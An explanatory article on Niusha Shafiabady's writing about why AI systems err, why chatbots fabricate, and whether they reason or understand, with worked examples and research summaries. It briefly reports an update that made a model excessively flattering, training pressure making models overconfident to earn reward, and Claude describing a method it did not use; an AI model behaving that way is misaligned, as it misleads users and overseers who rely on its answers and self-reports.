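# Niusha Shafiabady's articles in The Conversation explaining generative AI and chatbots

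## Who is Niusha Shafiabady, and what do the articles cover?

Niusha Shafiabady is a professor at Australian Catholic University in Sydney who builds prediction software and writes about artificial intelligence (AI) for general readers. Three of her articles on AI have appeared in The Conversation, a non-profit news site where academics explain their subjects to the public. The first, from June 2024, is about why AI systems make mistakes. The second, from October 2025, is a short answer to whether AI threatens human survival, and the third, from April 2026, is about AI-generated videos on TikTok. She has also written for several Australian foreign-policy and defence outlets, one of which published her fullest explanation of chatbots.

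### Career and expertise

Shafiabady comes from Tehran and took all her degrees there: software engineering, then mechatronics (the design of machines that combine mechanical parts, electronics and computing), then a doctorate in electrical engineering. According to *Demystifying artificial intelligence*, Damien Stannard's feature for Australian Catholic University, her main invention is an optimisation algorithm that she thought of at age eight, during a school science lesson on how sound travels through air. She coded it during her doctorate.

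An optimisation algorithm is a procedure for finding a very good option when there are too many to check one by one. Suppose a builder wants to put a crane where it can reach everything on a site and lift the most. The algorithm tries some positions, scores each one, and uses the scores to choose which to try next. The Conversation's author profile, *Niusha Shafiabady*, lists crane positioning among the applications. According to the profile, her algorithm has a European patent and bears her name.

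Shafiabady's field is computational intelligence, the branch of AI whose methods learn from data or search by trial and improvement instead of following a complete set of rules written by a programmer. Most of the work in the profile is prediction. She has built systems to predict loan repayment, wind speed and direction, floods, the rehabilitation of detainees, pipeline failures and crude oil price movements. The list gives no dates, clients or accuracy figures, so it is better evidence of the range of her work than of how well the systems performed.

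Shafiabady also made Ai-Labz, which nearly every account of her career mentions. Charles Darwin University's *Associate Prof Niusha Shafi Abady*, the staff page from her previous post, describes it as a "simple" tool for predictive analysis. She was a finalist for a South Australian women-in-innovation award in 2020 for her work on it. Stannard reports that Ai-Labz has powered various applications, most recently a system that reliably diagnoses lung diseases from scans, but Stannard gives no test results. Shafiabady has since made a second tool, which Australian Catholic University's *Professor Niusha Shafiabady* describes as a secure question-and-answer system for using AI safely.

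She arrived in Australia in 2018, after working at several universities, including the University of Nottingham. By June 2024 she was an associate professor at Charles Darwin University's Sydney campus. The date of her move to Australian Catholic University is a little unclear. Health Translation Queensland's *Niusha Safiabady*, a page with a 2024 copyright line, already lists her there, with an adjunct (honorary or part-time) post at Charles Darwin. But the author note under her *The election campAIgn*, a reprint from April 2025, and her profile at The Conversation still list only the Charles Darwin post. Most likely, she moved in the second half of 2024 and some author notes went out of date. She is now a full professor at Australian Catholic University, where she heads the information technology discipline and directs a lab called Women in AI for Social Good.

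This background fits some of the articles better than others. The systems Shafiabady describes for forecasting the weather or estimating who will commit a crime are close to things she has built herself. Language models and the long-term dangers of AI are further from her listed specialities, though there is some overlap, since language models also learn by optimisation. Her views on prediction systems probably deserve more deference than her views on language models or AI's long-term dangers.

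### How The Conversation works

The Conversation began in Melbourne in 2011 and now has editions in several countries. Technical.ly, an American technology news site, carries some of its articles. The site's *Author Archives* page explains that academics supply the expertise and work with journalists to make the articles clear. Typically an academic proposes an article or an editor asks for one, the academic writes it, a professional editor reworks it for general readers, and the academic approves the final text.

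The Conversation requires authors to be academics or researchers with expertise in their subject, and to disclose funding and outside interests relevant to the article. The disclosure rule matters for Shafiabady, who makes AI tools as well as commenting on them. Both rules help readers judge how far to trust an article, but they don't amount to peer review, in which other specialists examine a paper before a journal accepts it. An editor can ask for a source or a clearer sentence, but the technical judgements remain the author's.

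Other outlets may republish the articles for free if they credit the author and the site. The notice on Queensland University of Technology's copy of Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues' *Does AI pose an existential risk?* refers to a Creative Commons licence, a standard permission that lets anyone reuse a work on set conditions. An Indian news agency distributed the same article, and it appeared in The Week, an Indian magazine, on 6 October 2025, within a day or two of its first publication.

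It also makes her output look larger than it is, because some outlets change the headline. Shafiabady's author page at Open Forum, an Australian discussion site, lists reprints of the June 2024 article as "AI is not magic" and the April 2026 article as "The rotten fruit of AI slop".

### The articles

The Conversation has published three pieces on AI by Shafiabady:

- June 2024: *AI is not a magic wand* (2024), which the South African technology site Stuff also carried. Why do AI systems go wrong in ways that are hard to fix? Shafiabady gives four shortcomings, all of them to do with the data a system learns from.
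- October 2025: *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, by Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues (2025). Could AI bring about human extinction or a comparable catastrophe? Five experts answered separately. Shafiabady was one of the two who said yes.
- April 2026: *Unethical brain rot*, by Shafiabady and Dicke. Why are millions of people watching AI-generated soap operas about fruit, with storylines that include affairs, racism and sexual assault?

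Of these few articles, only the first is a full-length piece by Shafiabady alone. She contributed fewer than 200 words to the second and wrote the third with Theresa Dicke.

Five more pieces on AI appeared elsewhere. Three were in The Strategist, the commentary site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a defence think tank:

- May 2024: *Before applying AI to war, we'd better think about its limitations* (2024), on whether AI is accurate enough for life-or-death decisions.
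- July 2024: a piece on how AI will strengthen hackers, which an automated index of her work, *Niusha Shafiabady*, has under the title "Prepare for AI-Supercharged Hacking".
- April 2025: *How to spot AI influence in Australia's election campaign* (2025), on how voters can recognise AI-made campaign material and how parties use AI to target them.

The other two were for institutes that work on foreign policy:

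- November 2025: *AI didn't fire you. The board did*, in The Interpreter, the Lowy Institute's online magazine. Who is responsible when a company blames AI for redundancies? Her answer is the executives.
- By February 2026: *Why AI Sounds Like It Thinks And Why That Confusion Matters*, for the Australian Institute of International Affairs. Do chatbots think? Shafiabady's answer is no. Open Forum republished the essay on 1 February 2026 as "Why deep mind can't think".

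The automated index also has a November 2025 entry for The Conversation, "Superintelligence: News, Research, and Analysis". Judging by the title, this is a topic page that collects articles by many authors, not an article by her. Shafiabady sometimes writes on other subjects. *Niusha Shafiabady's recent articles*, a page on Australian commentator John Menadue's website, includes a piece on how clean energy is shifting power away from oil-producing countries.

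None of the articles located focuses on ChatGPT or reviews any other named model. ChatGPT comes up as a familiar example, and the June 2024 article opens with three notorious blunders: a New Zealand supermarket's meal planner that gave customers poisonous recipes, a New York City chatbot that advised people to break the law, and Google's AI Overview feature telling people to eat rocks. Shafiabady then makes claims about AI systems in general, without comparing this year's chatbots with last year's. General claims can last longer than product reviews, but they are harder to verify because what "AI" cannot do may depend on the system and the year.

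### Four basic terms

Training data are the examples from which an AI system learns its patterns. In the June 2024 article, Shafiabady imagines a system that forecasts a city's daily temperature. Its training data are the city's past temperatures.

Her article on war explains that developers show the system many examples from such data, and it improves by gradually reducing its errors. For instance, given the weather up to 3 March of some past year, the temperature system might guess 24 degrees for 4 March, when the true figure was 27. The training procedure then slightly shifts each of the many adjustable numbers in the system's formulas, so that the same input would give an answer a little closer to 27. It repeats this for other days, many thousands of times.

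Developers then need to test the system on data it has not seen before, because it can do well on old examples simply by memorising them. A temperature system that has stored every day from 2000 to 2020 would score perfectly on those years but might be useless for predicting tomorrow's temperature. Test results also depend partly on who built the system. Shafiabady suggests that in a civilian application a good specialist might reach 95% accuracy where a mediocre one gets 70% from the same training data. She offers these figures as a rule of thumb, without citing a study.

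Predictive AI estimates an outcome or assigns a label. The temperature system estimates an outcome. A bank's system for loan applications may instead compare an applicant's income, debts and payment history with the patterns it found among past borrowers, then label the applicant as likely or unlikely to repay. Nearly all the systems in Shafiabady's author profile are predictive.

Generative AI produces new text, images, sound or video in response to a request. The supermarket meal planner, for example, writes a recipe using the ingredients a customer has left in the fridge and types in. The fruit videos on TikTok are also made with generative AI.

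A large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a generative system trained on vast amounts of text. In her essay for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Shafiabady explains that such a model learns to predict which words are likely to come next. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a polite note to a neighbour about a noisy dog, and the model has so far produced "I'm sorry to bother you, but your dog". The model assigns a probability to every word it could add next. "Has" might get 30%, "keeps" 20% and "piano" almost nothing (these figures are invented). The system picks one of the likely words, adds it, and repeats the calculation for the next word. Real models work with fragments of words as well as whole ones. To turn such a model into a chatbot, developers train it further to answer requests instead of merely continuing them.

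So a large language model is also a kind of predictor, and the line between predictive and generative AI is less sharp than the two names suggest. The practical difference is in their output. Anyone can check a forecast of 24 degrees against a thermometer the next day, and a bank eventually learns whether the borrower repaid. Errors in generated text are harder to count and often harder to notice, because there is no single correct note to a neighbour and a poisonous recipe can read perfectly well. The difference also matters when reading the June 2024 article, because the three blunders at its start all came from generative systems, while the examples Shafiabady then uses to explain AI's shortcomings, such as the temperature forecaster, are nearly all predictive.

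## Why do AI systems make mistakes?

In *AI is not a magic wand*, which Stuff republished, Shafiabady traces AI systems' mistakes to their training data. The data may not cover a situation, or it may contain too few examples of one kind, go out of date, or have labels that don't suit the task. Her account works fairly well for prediction systems, but her remedy for bias works less often than she implies, and chaos theory is a poor explanation of why continuously trained systems go wrong. She also leaves out chatbots' most familiar error, presenting falsehoods as fact.

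### Unfamiliar situations

An AI system trained on past data will eventually encounter something new. Shafiabady's example is a military plane with an AI autopilot. The autopilot can handle obstacles like those in its training data, but an enemy could create a kind of obstacle the data didn't include, and the plane might fly straight into it.

The general name for this problem is distribution shift, a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it is used on. This can happen without a deliberate attack. For example, a system that learned to read scans from one hospital's machine may do worse on scans from another hospital's machine.

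Shafiabady proposes training the system for every circumstance the developers know of, though she concedes that this can be an insurmountable task. It is especially hard against an enemy, who will look for whatever the developers missed. Another option, which she doesn't mention, is to have the system recognise when an input is far from its training data and hand control to a human. For an autopilot, that only helps if the pilot has time to react.

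Shafiabady slightly overstates the risk when she writes that a system will most likely make a wrong decision when given input unlike its training data. The risk depends largely on how different the input is. A temperature forecasting system whose training data includes no day of exactly 31.4 degrees with a north wind can still do well, because the data includes many similar days. It would probably do badly if someone used it for a city on another continent.

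### Unbalanced data

Shafiabady's second example is a system that predicts whether a person will commit a crime. She writes that if most people in the training data belong to group A and few to group B, the predictions will make group A seem more likely to offend. Developers can address this by "balancing" the data, for instance with synthetic (computer-generated) examples.

But the crime rate a model learns for a group depends on more than the number of people from that group in the data. In an invented example, 10% of each group offends, and the data cover 10,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B. Police watch group A more closely, so they record 800 offenders in A (8%) and only 40 in B (4%). A model trained on these records learns, falsely, that members of A are twice as likely to offend.

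Suppose a developer makes the groups the same size. Dropping 9,000 members of A at random leaves 1,000 people and about 80 recorded offenders, which is still 8%. Including each member of B ten times gives 10,000 people and 400 recorded offenders, which is still 4%. Adding synthetic members of B wouldn't change the rate either if the program that generates them was trained on the same records, since about 4% of them would be marked as offenders too.

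The error comes from the records, which count only the offenders police caught. If the developer knew that police catch 80% of offenders in A and 40% in B, they could calculate the true offending rate, which is 10% in both (8% ÷ 0.8 and 4% ÷ 0.4). But the records don't contain those catch rates, so the developer would need another source, such as a survey that asks people about crimes they never reported.

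Shafiabady may mean a stronger kind of balancing, which evens out the share of recorded offenders as well as the number of people. The two groups would then look equally likely to offend, which is correct here only because the example assumes they are. The data would still label 60 uncaught offenders in B as innocent.

Balancing the training data helps when a group is too small for the model to learn its patterns. Suppose a skin cancer detector learns from 9,900 photographs of pale skin and 100 of dark skin, all with correct labels. Training reduces the total error, and the 100 photographs contribute little to that total, so the model may rely on features that only work for pale skin. The developer can balance the two groups by making each photograph of dark skin count 99 times as much. Collecting more photographs of dark skin is better, because extra weight adds no new information.

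Balancing the training data can also help when one outcome is rare. If 1% of borrowers default, a model that always predicts repayment is 99% accurate but useless. Training on equal numbers of defaulters and repayers makes the model learn what distinguishes them, though the developer must then lower its estimates of default risk to match the real rate. Shafiabady defines unbalanced data as too many examples of one outcome and too few of another, which fits the loan example better than her own example about crime.

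### Outdated training

The third shortcoming is that the city temperature forecaster will become less and less accurate if a severe climatic event disrupts the usual weather after training has finished. The remedy is to keep training the system on the latest temperatures while it is in use. Engineers call this "online" training, which here means continuous, not internet-based.

Shafiabady warns that an AI system may get out of control, and she uses chaos theory to explain why. She writes that most AI systems are sensitive to initial conditions, and that developers can't choose the right conditions without knowing what data will arrive later.

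In a chaotic system such as the weather, a tiny difference at the start grows until long-range prediction becomes impossible. Training is somewhat sensitive in this way. Two runs that begin from different random numbers produce different models, which may disagree about individual cases. But the two models usually end up about equally accurate, so sensitivity to the starting point is not the same as loss of control. A continuously trained system can also go badly wrong without any chaos.

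One reason is a feedback loop, in which a system's predictions change the data it later learns from. Suppose groups A and B live in separate districts, and police catch offenders in proportion to the patrols they send. Per 100 residents, they catch 8 in A and 4 in B. The model's predictions lead them to move a quarter of B's patrols to A, so the next year they catch 9 in A and 3 in B. The model retrains on the new records, police move a quarter of B's remaining patrols, and the figures become 9.75 and 2.25. The gap widens predictably even though offending hasn't changed.

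Language models may face a slower version of this problem. In *New sources of inaccuracy?*, Shao (2025) describes a possible loop in which AI-written errors enter the training data of later models while new human writing becomes scarce. Researchers call the resulting decline model collapse.

Another danger is catastrophic forgetting. A neural network stores everything it learns in the same set of adjustable numbers, so training on new data can overwrite what it learned before. A temperature forecaster that trains only on data from a long heatwave may get worse at forecasting winter. Corrupted inputs are a simpler problem. If a broken sensor reports 60 degrees every day, the system will learn to predict 60 degrees.

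These explanations are more useful than chaos theory because developers can act on them. They can mix old examples with the new ones, check data before training on it, test each new version on a fixed set of questions, and go back to the previous version if the new one is worse. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) mentions such a reversal, after an update made an earlier model excessively flattering. GPT-5 also used some continuous training at launch. Its router, the component that chose which of several models answered each request, kept learning from signals such as users switching models.

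Chatbots go out of date too. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a 2026 report by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, covers 22 questions that the charity asked leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, but the chatbots sometimes presented old policies or figures as current. The usual remedy is to have chatbots search the web before answering, which doesn't require retraining.

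### Unsuitable labels

Shafiabady's last example is a system that sorts people into "tall" and "short". If someone of 170 cm is labelled tall in the training data, how should the system classify someone of 169.5 cm? She suggests adding a "medium" label. More generally, she recommends involving a subject expert when collecting the data, and says that choosing the relevant information takes a great deal of knowledge and experience.

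Adding a medium label mostly moves the problem to the new cut-offs. If medium runs from 165 to 175 cm, people of 174.9 and 175.1 cm still get different labels. For height, it would be better to record the centimetres and let users choose their own cut-off.

The advice about experts is stronger, especially in medicine, where Shafiabady warns that poor labels can do real harm. An expert can notice when a label measures the wrong thing. A criminologist, for instance, would know that arrest records don't capture all offending. The crime example is therefore at least as much a problem of poor labels as of unbalanced data.

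### What went wrong with the three chatbots?

None of these four shortcomings fully explains any of the chatbot failures at the start of the article.

The poisonous recipes came from the Savey Meal-bot, made for the supermarket chain Pak'nSave. According to Supermarket News' *AI Versus The Consumer*, it used GPT-3, an early large language model. The NZ Herald reported that some users were testing the bot's limits. When one of them, the political commentator Liam Hehir, entered water, bleach and ammonia, the bot returned an "aromatic water mix" that would have produced toxic chloramine gas. The chain's parent company told Newshub (2023) that it had included rules to block items that aren't ingredients, but these evidently didn't work.

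The bot lacked an effective check on the ingredients. The case looks a little like Shafiabady's first shortcoming, since the designers expected leftovers and got cleaning products, but GPT-3's training data very likely included some of the common warnings against mixing bleach and ammonia.

The cause of the New York chatbot's mistakes is harder to identify. The city said the chatbot could give business owners trusted information from more than 2,000 official web pages. Yet The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) documents that the chatbot told them they could take workers' tips and refuse cash, both of which are illegal. The chatbot also said they could use it for professional business advice, although a notice on the same page told them not to.

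Outdated training probably didn't cause the answer about cash, because the city passed the relevant law in 2020 and launched the bot in 2023. The news reports don't give a technical cause, but the system may have failed to find the right page, or found it and misreported it. The city had taken the bot down by 4 February 2026, after Mayor Zohran Mamdani called it "functionally unusable", according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

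Google's AI Overview feature, which writes summaries based on web search results, advised people to eat rocks. Google's explanation, *AI Overviews*, says that practically nobody had searched for "How many rocks should I eat?" before, and that few serious pages discussed the question. A geological software company had republished a satirical article that did. The article apparently came from the Onion, as Fortune (2024) reported. Google's system drew on the article and linked to it.

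*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites a distinction between factuality errors, which conflict with the real world, and faithfulness errors, which conflict with the material or instructions given to the model. The rocks answer was factually wrong but faithful to its source. It comes closest to Shafiabady's fourth shortcoming, unsuitable data, but the bad text was in a page the system found when someone asked the question, so better labels in the training data would not have removed it. Google instead limited the use of satire and improved its detection of nonsensical questions.

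### Why do chatbots make things up?

A chatbot can also produce a falsehood without a bad source or a trick question. Researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of the researchers, Adam Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

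*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces such answers to both stages of a chatbot's training. In the first, a model learns from text and picks up things that follow a pattern, such as spelling, with few errors. Birthdays don't follow a pattern, so a model can learn Einstein's because it appears many times in the text, but it can't work out an obscure person's birthday from their name.

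Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum rate of fabrication for facts like these. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should fabricate at least about 20% of the time when it gives birthdays. Similarly, if 20 of the 100 birds in a birdwatcher's log are the only one of their species, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next bird will be a species not yet in the log. Facts that appear once in the training data likewise indicate how many others are missing. When a birthday is missing, a model that imitates confident text will tend to produce a confident date.

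More generally, they prove that writing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Suppose a model had to separate true statements from random errors in a list containing equal numbers of each. Its rate of false statements when writing would be at least about twice its error rate when sorting the list. This result assumes that there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with birthdays, and that the model's probabilities roughly match those in the training text. The result holds even if every training document is accurate.

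The proof has to simplify what counts as true. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory used an odder definition, under which a model trained on Wikipedia "hallucinated" whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a correct one. The 2025 paper separates valid statements from errors but assumes that the training data contain no errors. Real data do contain errors, and models also repeat common misconceptions, so some falsehoods are not guesses.

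The model doesn't learn to admit ignorance in the second stage, when developers turn it into a chatbot, and Kalai and colleagues blame the tests developers use to judge models. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

Suppose two models take a 100-question test, and both can reliably answer 60 of the questions. On the other 40, one model guesses, with a 25% chance of being right each time, while the other answers "I don't know".

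| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score with no penalty | Score with 3 points off per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that guesses | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | −20 |
| Model that admits ignorance | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

The guesser scores higher under ordinary grading, despite its 30 false answers. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. With a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper mistakenly gives 2.) An answer with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*, so guessing improves the expected score only when the model is confident enough.

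The incentive is clear, but the paper does not measure how much of today's fabrication the incentive causes. There is some support in OpenAI's account of GPT-5, which says models may become overconfident about uncertain answers in order to earn a high reward in training.

Shao is more pessimistic, arguing that fabrication will persist as long as models work by predicting the next word. Kalai and colleagues argue that it is not inevitable. A system that answered a fixed set of questions from a database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never fabricate, though it would be far less useful than a chatbot. The wide differences between current language models also suggest that much depends on how developers train them.

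### How often do chatbots fabricate?

Fabrication became rarer in 2025, at least on the tests that developers reported. When OpenAI removed the images from questions about images, its earlier model o3 still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched a more recent test of factual knowledge, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, in October 2026. It covers business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. The rest are partial answers and refusals. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. These rates are not shares of all answers, and the company had removed questions that had become too easy, so readers can infer little from them about everyday use.

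The test also has a net score, which rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon scored highest, with 54. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, 68%, but had a net score of only 46. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable got about 22% of all questions wrong, while Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Much as in the invented test above, penalising wrong answers changes which model ranks higher.

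Other tests give very different figures. *PhantomBench* (2026) measures how models respond to questions about terms and entities that don't exist. Its six main models, mostly older ones that anyone can download, fabricated answers between 7.3% (Llama 3.1 8B) and 73.3% (Gemma 3) of the time. The models fabricated answers 33.4% of the time when asked what an invented concept meant, but 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. The models that most often declined to answer questions about invented concepts also tended to decline more often when asked about real ones.

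## Do chatbots understand what they say?

In her essay for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Shafiabady argues that chatbots "do not think, understand, or know what they are saying", and that people who believe otherwise will let machines take the blame for human decisions. The warning about blame is sound, but her denial combines three claims, and the evidence for each differs. Current systems do reason, at least in a practical sense. Whether they understand depends largely on what "understand" means, and nobody has a reliable test for whether they are conscious.

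### Shafiabady's argument

A language model answers a prompt by predicting the most plausible next words, so Shafiabady concludes in the essay that it isn't reasoning about the world or reflecting on meaning. It seems to think only because its output is fluent and suits the context.

Shafiabady writes that people fall for this because humans evolved to treat language as a sign of a mind. For example, the neuroscientist Anil Seth writes in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* that AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is rather similar internally to a language model, yet he knows of nobody who has called it conscious. Shafiabady adds that AI systems exploit this habit unintentionally. That is only partly right, because companies have some control over it. Lin (2026) notes in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that chatbots' interfaces and later training encourage them to reply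 in the first person and in a reassuring tone.

Shafiabady also rejects the comparison between AI training and a child's learning. A child forms concepts through perception and interaction, while an AI system adjusts its parameters (the numbers in its formulas) to fit patterns in data. In her view, optimisation alone can produce behaviour that looks like learning.

Finally, people who treat a chatbot's output as authoritative may defer to it and then blame the machine for the errors. Shafiabady is most concerned about this in education, healthcare, law and public administration.

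### How does next-word prediction work?

In the example of the note to a neighbour, the model gave each possible next word a probability. To calculate such probabilities for the unfinished sentence "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model first splits it into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Many layers of calculation then combine the lists, so that the numbers for "is" reflect the whole sentence. The model uses these numbers to calculate the probabilities, say 60% for "Austin", 30% for "Houston" and 10% for "Dallas" (invented figures that ignore all other tokens).

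The software around the model can either always pick the most likely token or draw one at random according to the probabilities. Developers can also adjust the probabilities with a setting called temperature, *T*, which raises each one to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 100%. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities, which become about 78%, 20% and 2% after rescaling.

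Training improves these probabilities much as it improves a temperature forecast. It adjusts the parameters slightly to bring the prediction closer to the right answer, which here is the token that came next in the training data. The usual measure of error is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token. The error is 0.11 if the model gave "Austin" 90%, 0.51 if it gave 60%, and 4.6 if it gave 1%.

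### What does the essay leave out?

Shafiabady's account doesn't cover the later stages of training current chatbots. In these stages, developers train the model on examples of instructions with good responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training favours those that earn a high reward. The reward may depend on which answers people prefer, whether an answer is correct, or whether a task is complete.

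Suppose the task is to multiply 17 by 24. The model writes eight attempts, and a program finds that three reach the right answer, 408. Each right answer earns one point, so the average reward is 3/8, or 0.375. A simple version of one common method subtracts this average from each attempt's reward, so right attempts score 0.625 and wrong ones score −0.375. Training then makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to these scores. Developers can do the same with code that must pass a set of tests. They can also reward each step of the working, which Hammond (2026), in *Time to take AI consciousness seriously*, says can greatly improve performance.

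The model still produces one token at a time, but some tokens are now likely because they led to correct answers in training, not only because a human writer would have written them. "The most plausible continuation" therefore describes the first stage of training well, but not this later one.

Many current systems also write out their reasoning before they answer. This helps because each step becomes part of the input for the next. A model that can't multiply 17 by 24 in a single pass may be able to write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, and then add the two.

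This shows why Shafiabady can't rule out reasoning in chatbots by describing their training, though it doesn't prove that they reason. Next-word training only scores the probability a model gives to the next word. A model could complete the Dallas sentence because it memorised that sentence or worked out the state and then the state's capital. Both methods can get the same score. Lin similarly accepts that models predict the next word but rejects this as a complete account of what they can do. Correct answers don't reveal which method a model used, so researchers have to look inside the model or set it problems whose answers it can't have memorised.

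They also need to know whether they are testing for reasoning, understanding or consciousness. Reasoning means reaching a conclusion through intermediate steps. Understanding means, roughly, grasping an idea well enough to use it correctly in new situations. Consciousness means having experiences. A newborn baby presumably feels hunger without being able to follow an argument, and a chess program works through thousands of positions, presumably without feeling anything.

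### Do chatbots reason?

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic studied the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024. They built a more readable substitute for the model out of "features", patterns of activity that often match a recognisable concept such as Texas. They traced how the features influenced one another, then tested the results by suppressing or activating features in the original model.

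The model correctly completed one of their prompts, the Dallas sentence, with "Austin". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, found using a similar sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". If it had only memorised a sentence about Dallas, swapping the state would not have produced California's capital. The researchers also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin that skipped the Texas step, so the model was using both methods at once.

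Another experiment tested whether the model plans ahead. Given a line of verse ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began, rather than only when the model reached the end and needed a rhyme. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line in "habit" and changed earlier words to fit. They also activated features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word 70% of the time.

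These experiments show that a language model can infer and plan, but not how often it does. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes.

An unsolved problem is a different kind of test, because the model can't have memorised the answer. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a row give 8 pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives 12. Erdős found that for large numbers of points, a carefully spaced grid gives slightly more pairs. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, so the maximum number of pairs would grow only slightly faster than *n*.

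In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its general-purpose reasoning models, not one built for mathematics, had disproved the conjecture. The model proved that, for infinitely many values of *n*, some arrangements have at least *n* to the power 1 + *δ* pairs, where *δ* is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that *δ* can be 0.014. The proof uses algebraic number theory to build a grid in many dimensions and then projects it onto the flat surface. Outside mathematicians checked the proof.

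Most experts had believed Erdős's unit distance conjecture, so the most plausible continuation of the existing literature was that it is true. The model concluded that it is false. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), the number theorist Arul Shankar describes the model's written reasoning, which OpenAI released in abridged form. The model went quickly through a wide range of ideas, mostly looking for a counterexample, and became methodical once it reached the crucial idea.

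The mathematicians disagreed somewhat about how deep the idea was. Timothy Gowers proposes measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest list of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. The first hint here would be to look for a counterexample, and he suspects the whole list is fairly short. He still calls the result a milestone and expects AI to solve many more hard problems. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, Melanie Matchett Wood said the literature contained very similar ideas, which the model hadn't credited.

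These reservations are about originality. A proof that combines known tools still fails if one step doesn't follow from the earlier ones, so it is hard to see what the model did as anything other than reasoning. Shafiabady published her essay before this result, but more than ten months after Anthropic's experiments.

### Do they understand?

An old argument against chatbots understanding what they say is that they have only words to go on. In 1990, Stevan Harnad compared this to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, in which every definition leads to more symbols the learner can't read. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which calls the field "deeply divided" on the question, discusses a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller called the octopus test. A very clever octopus taps the cable between two people on separate islands and learns to imitate their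 messages. When one of them meets an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus can't give useful advice because it has never seen a bear or a stick.

Shafiabady's contrast with a child is a version of this argument. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, add that infants learn through touch, movement, imitation and shared attention, and that these experiences support abstract thought later. Children also need far less data. Shahamiri, in *Artificial intelligence's limited 'intelligence'*, writes that a child can tell cats from dogs after a few examples, while an AI model needs tens of thousands of images.

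These differences are real, but Shafiabady's contrast is a little unfair because it compares a mechanism of learning ("adjusts parameters") with a result ("forms concepts"). A child's brain also learns by adjusting connections between its cells. Lindsey and colleagues investigated whether adjusting parameters can produce concepts. They asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found that it used largely the same features in all three languages. When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", taken from an English prompt, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. These features look like concepts that aren't tied to any one word.

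A model trained only on text doesn't connect "hot" to the feeling of heat. According to the grounding argument, understanding the word requires that connection. Many newer models also learn from images, and some run software and receive the results. This gives them some contact with things other than text, though much less than a child has.

The way models fail is stronger evidence against understanding, because it doesn't depend on how they learned. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that exams work for people because humans misunderstand ideas in a limited number of ways, so a few good questions can reveal whether a student has grasped an idea. If models misunderstand in other ways, they can pass the same exam without grasping the idea. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to write lines that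 fit it, and then recognised that its own lines didn't rhyme.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example that met set conditions, and 40% of the time when asked to edit one. The models misjudged whether an example fit the concept about 27% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper reports this rate as 55% because it uses a scale where 100% means guessing.

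All seven models are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The assumption about people is also too strong, since many students can recite a definition they can't apply. Still, a model that makes an error and immediately identifies it is failing in an unusual way. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) also finds that models apply concepts inconsistently, and takes this as evidence that they lack robust, human-like understanding.

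An Anthropic experiment with its model Claude supports Shafiabady's remark that an AI system doesn't know what it has learned. Claude added 36 and 59 by estimating a total of about 92 and separately working out that the last digit must be 5, which gives 95. When asked how it had done this, it described the school method of carrying the one rather than the method it had learned to use.

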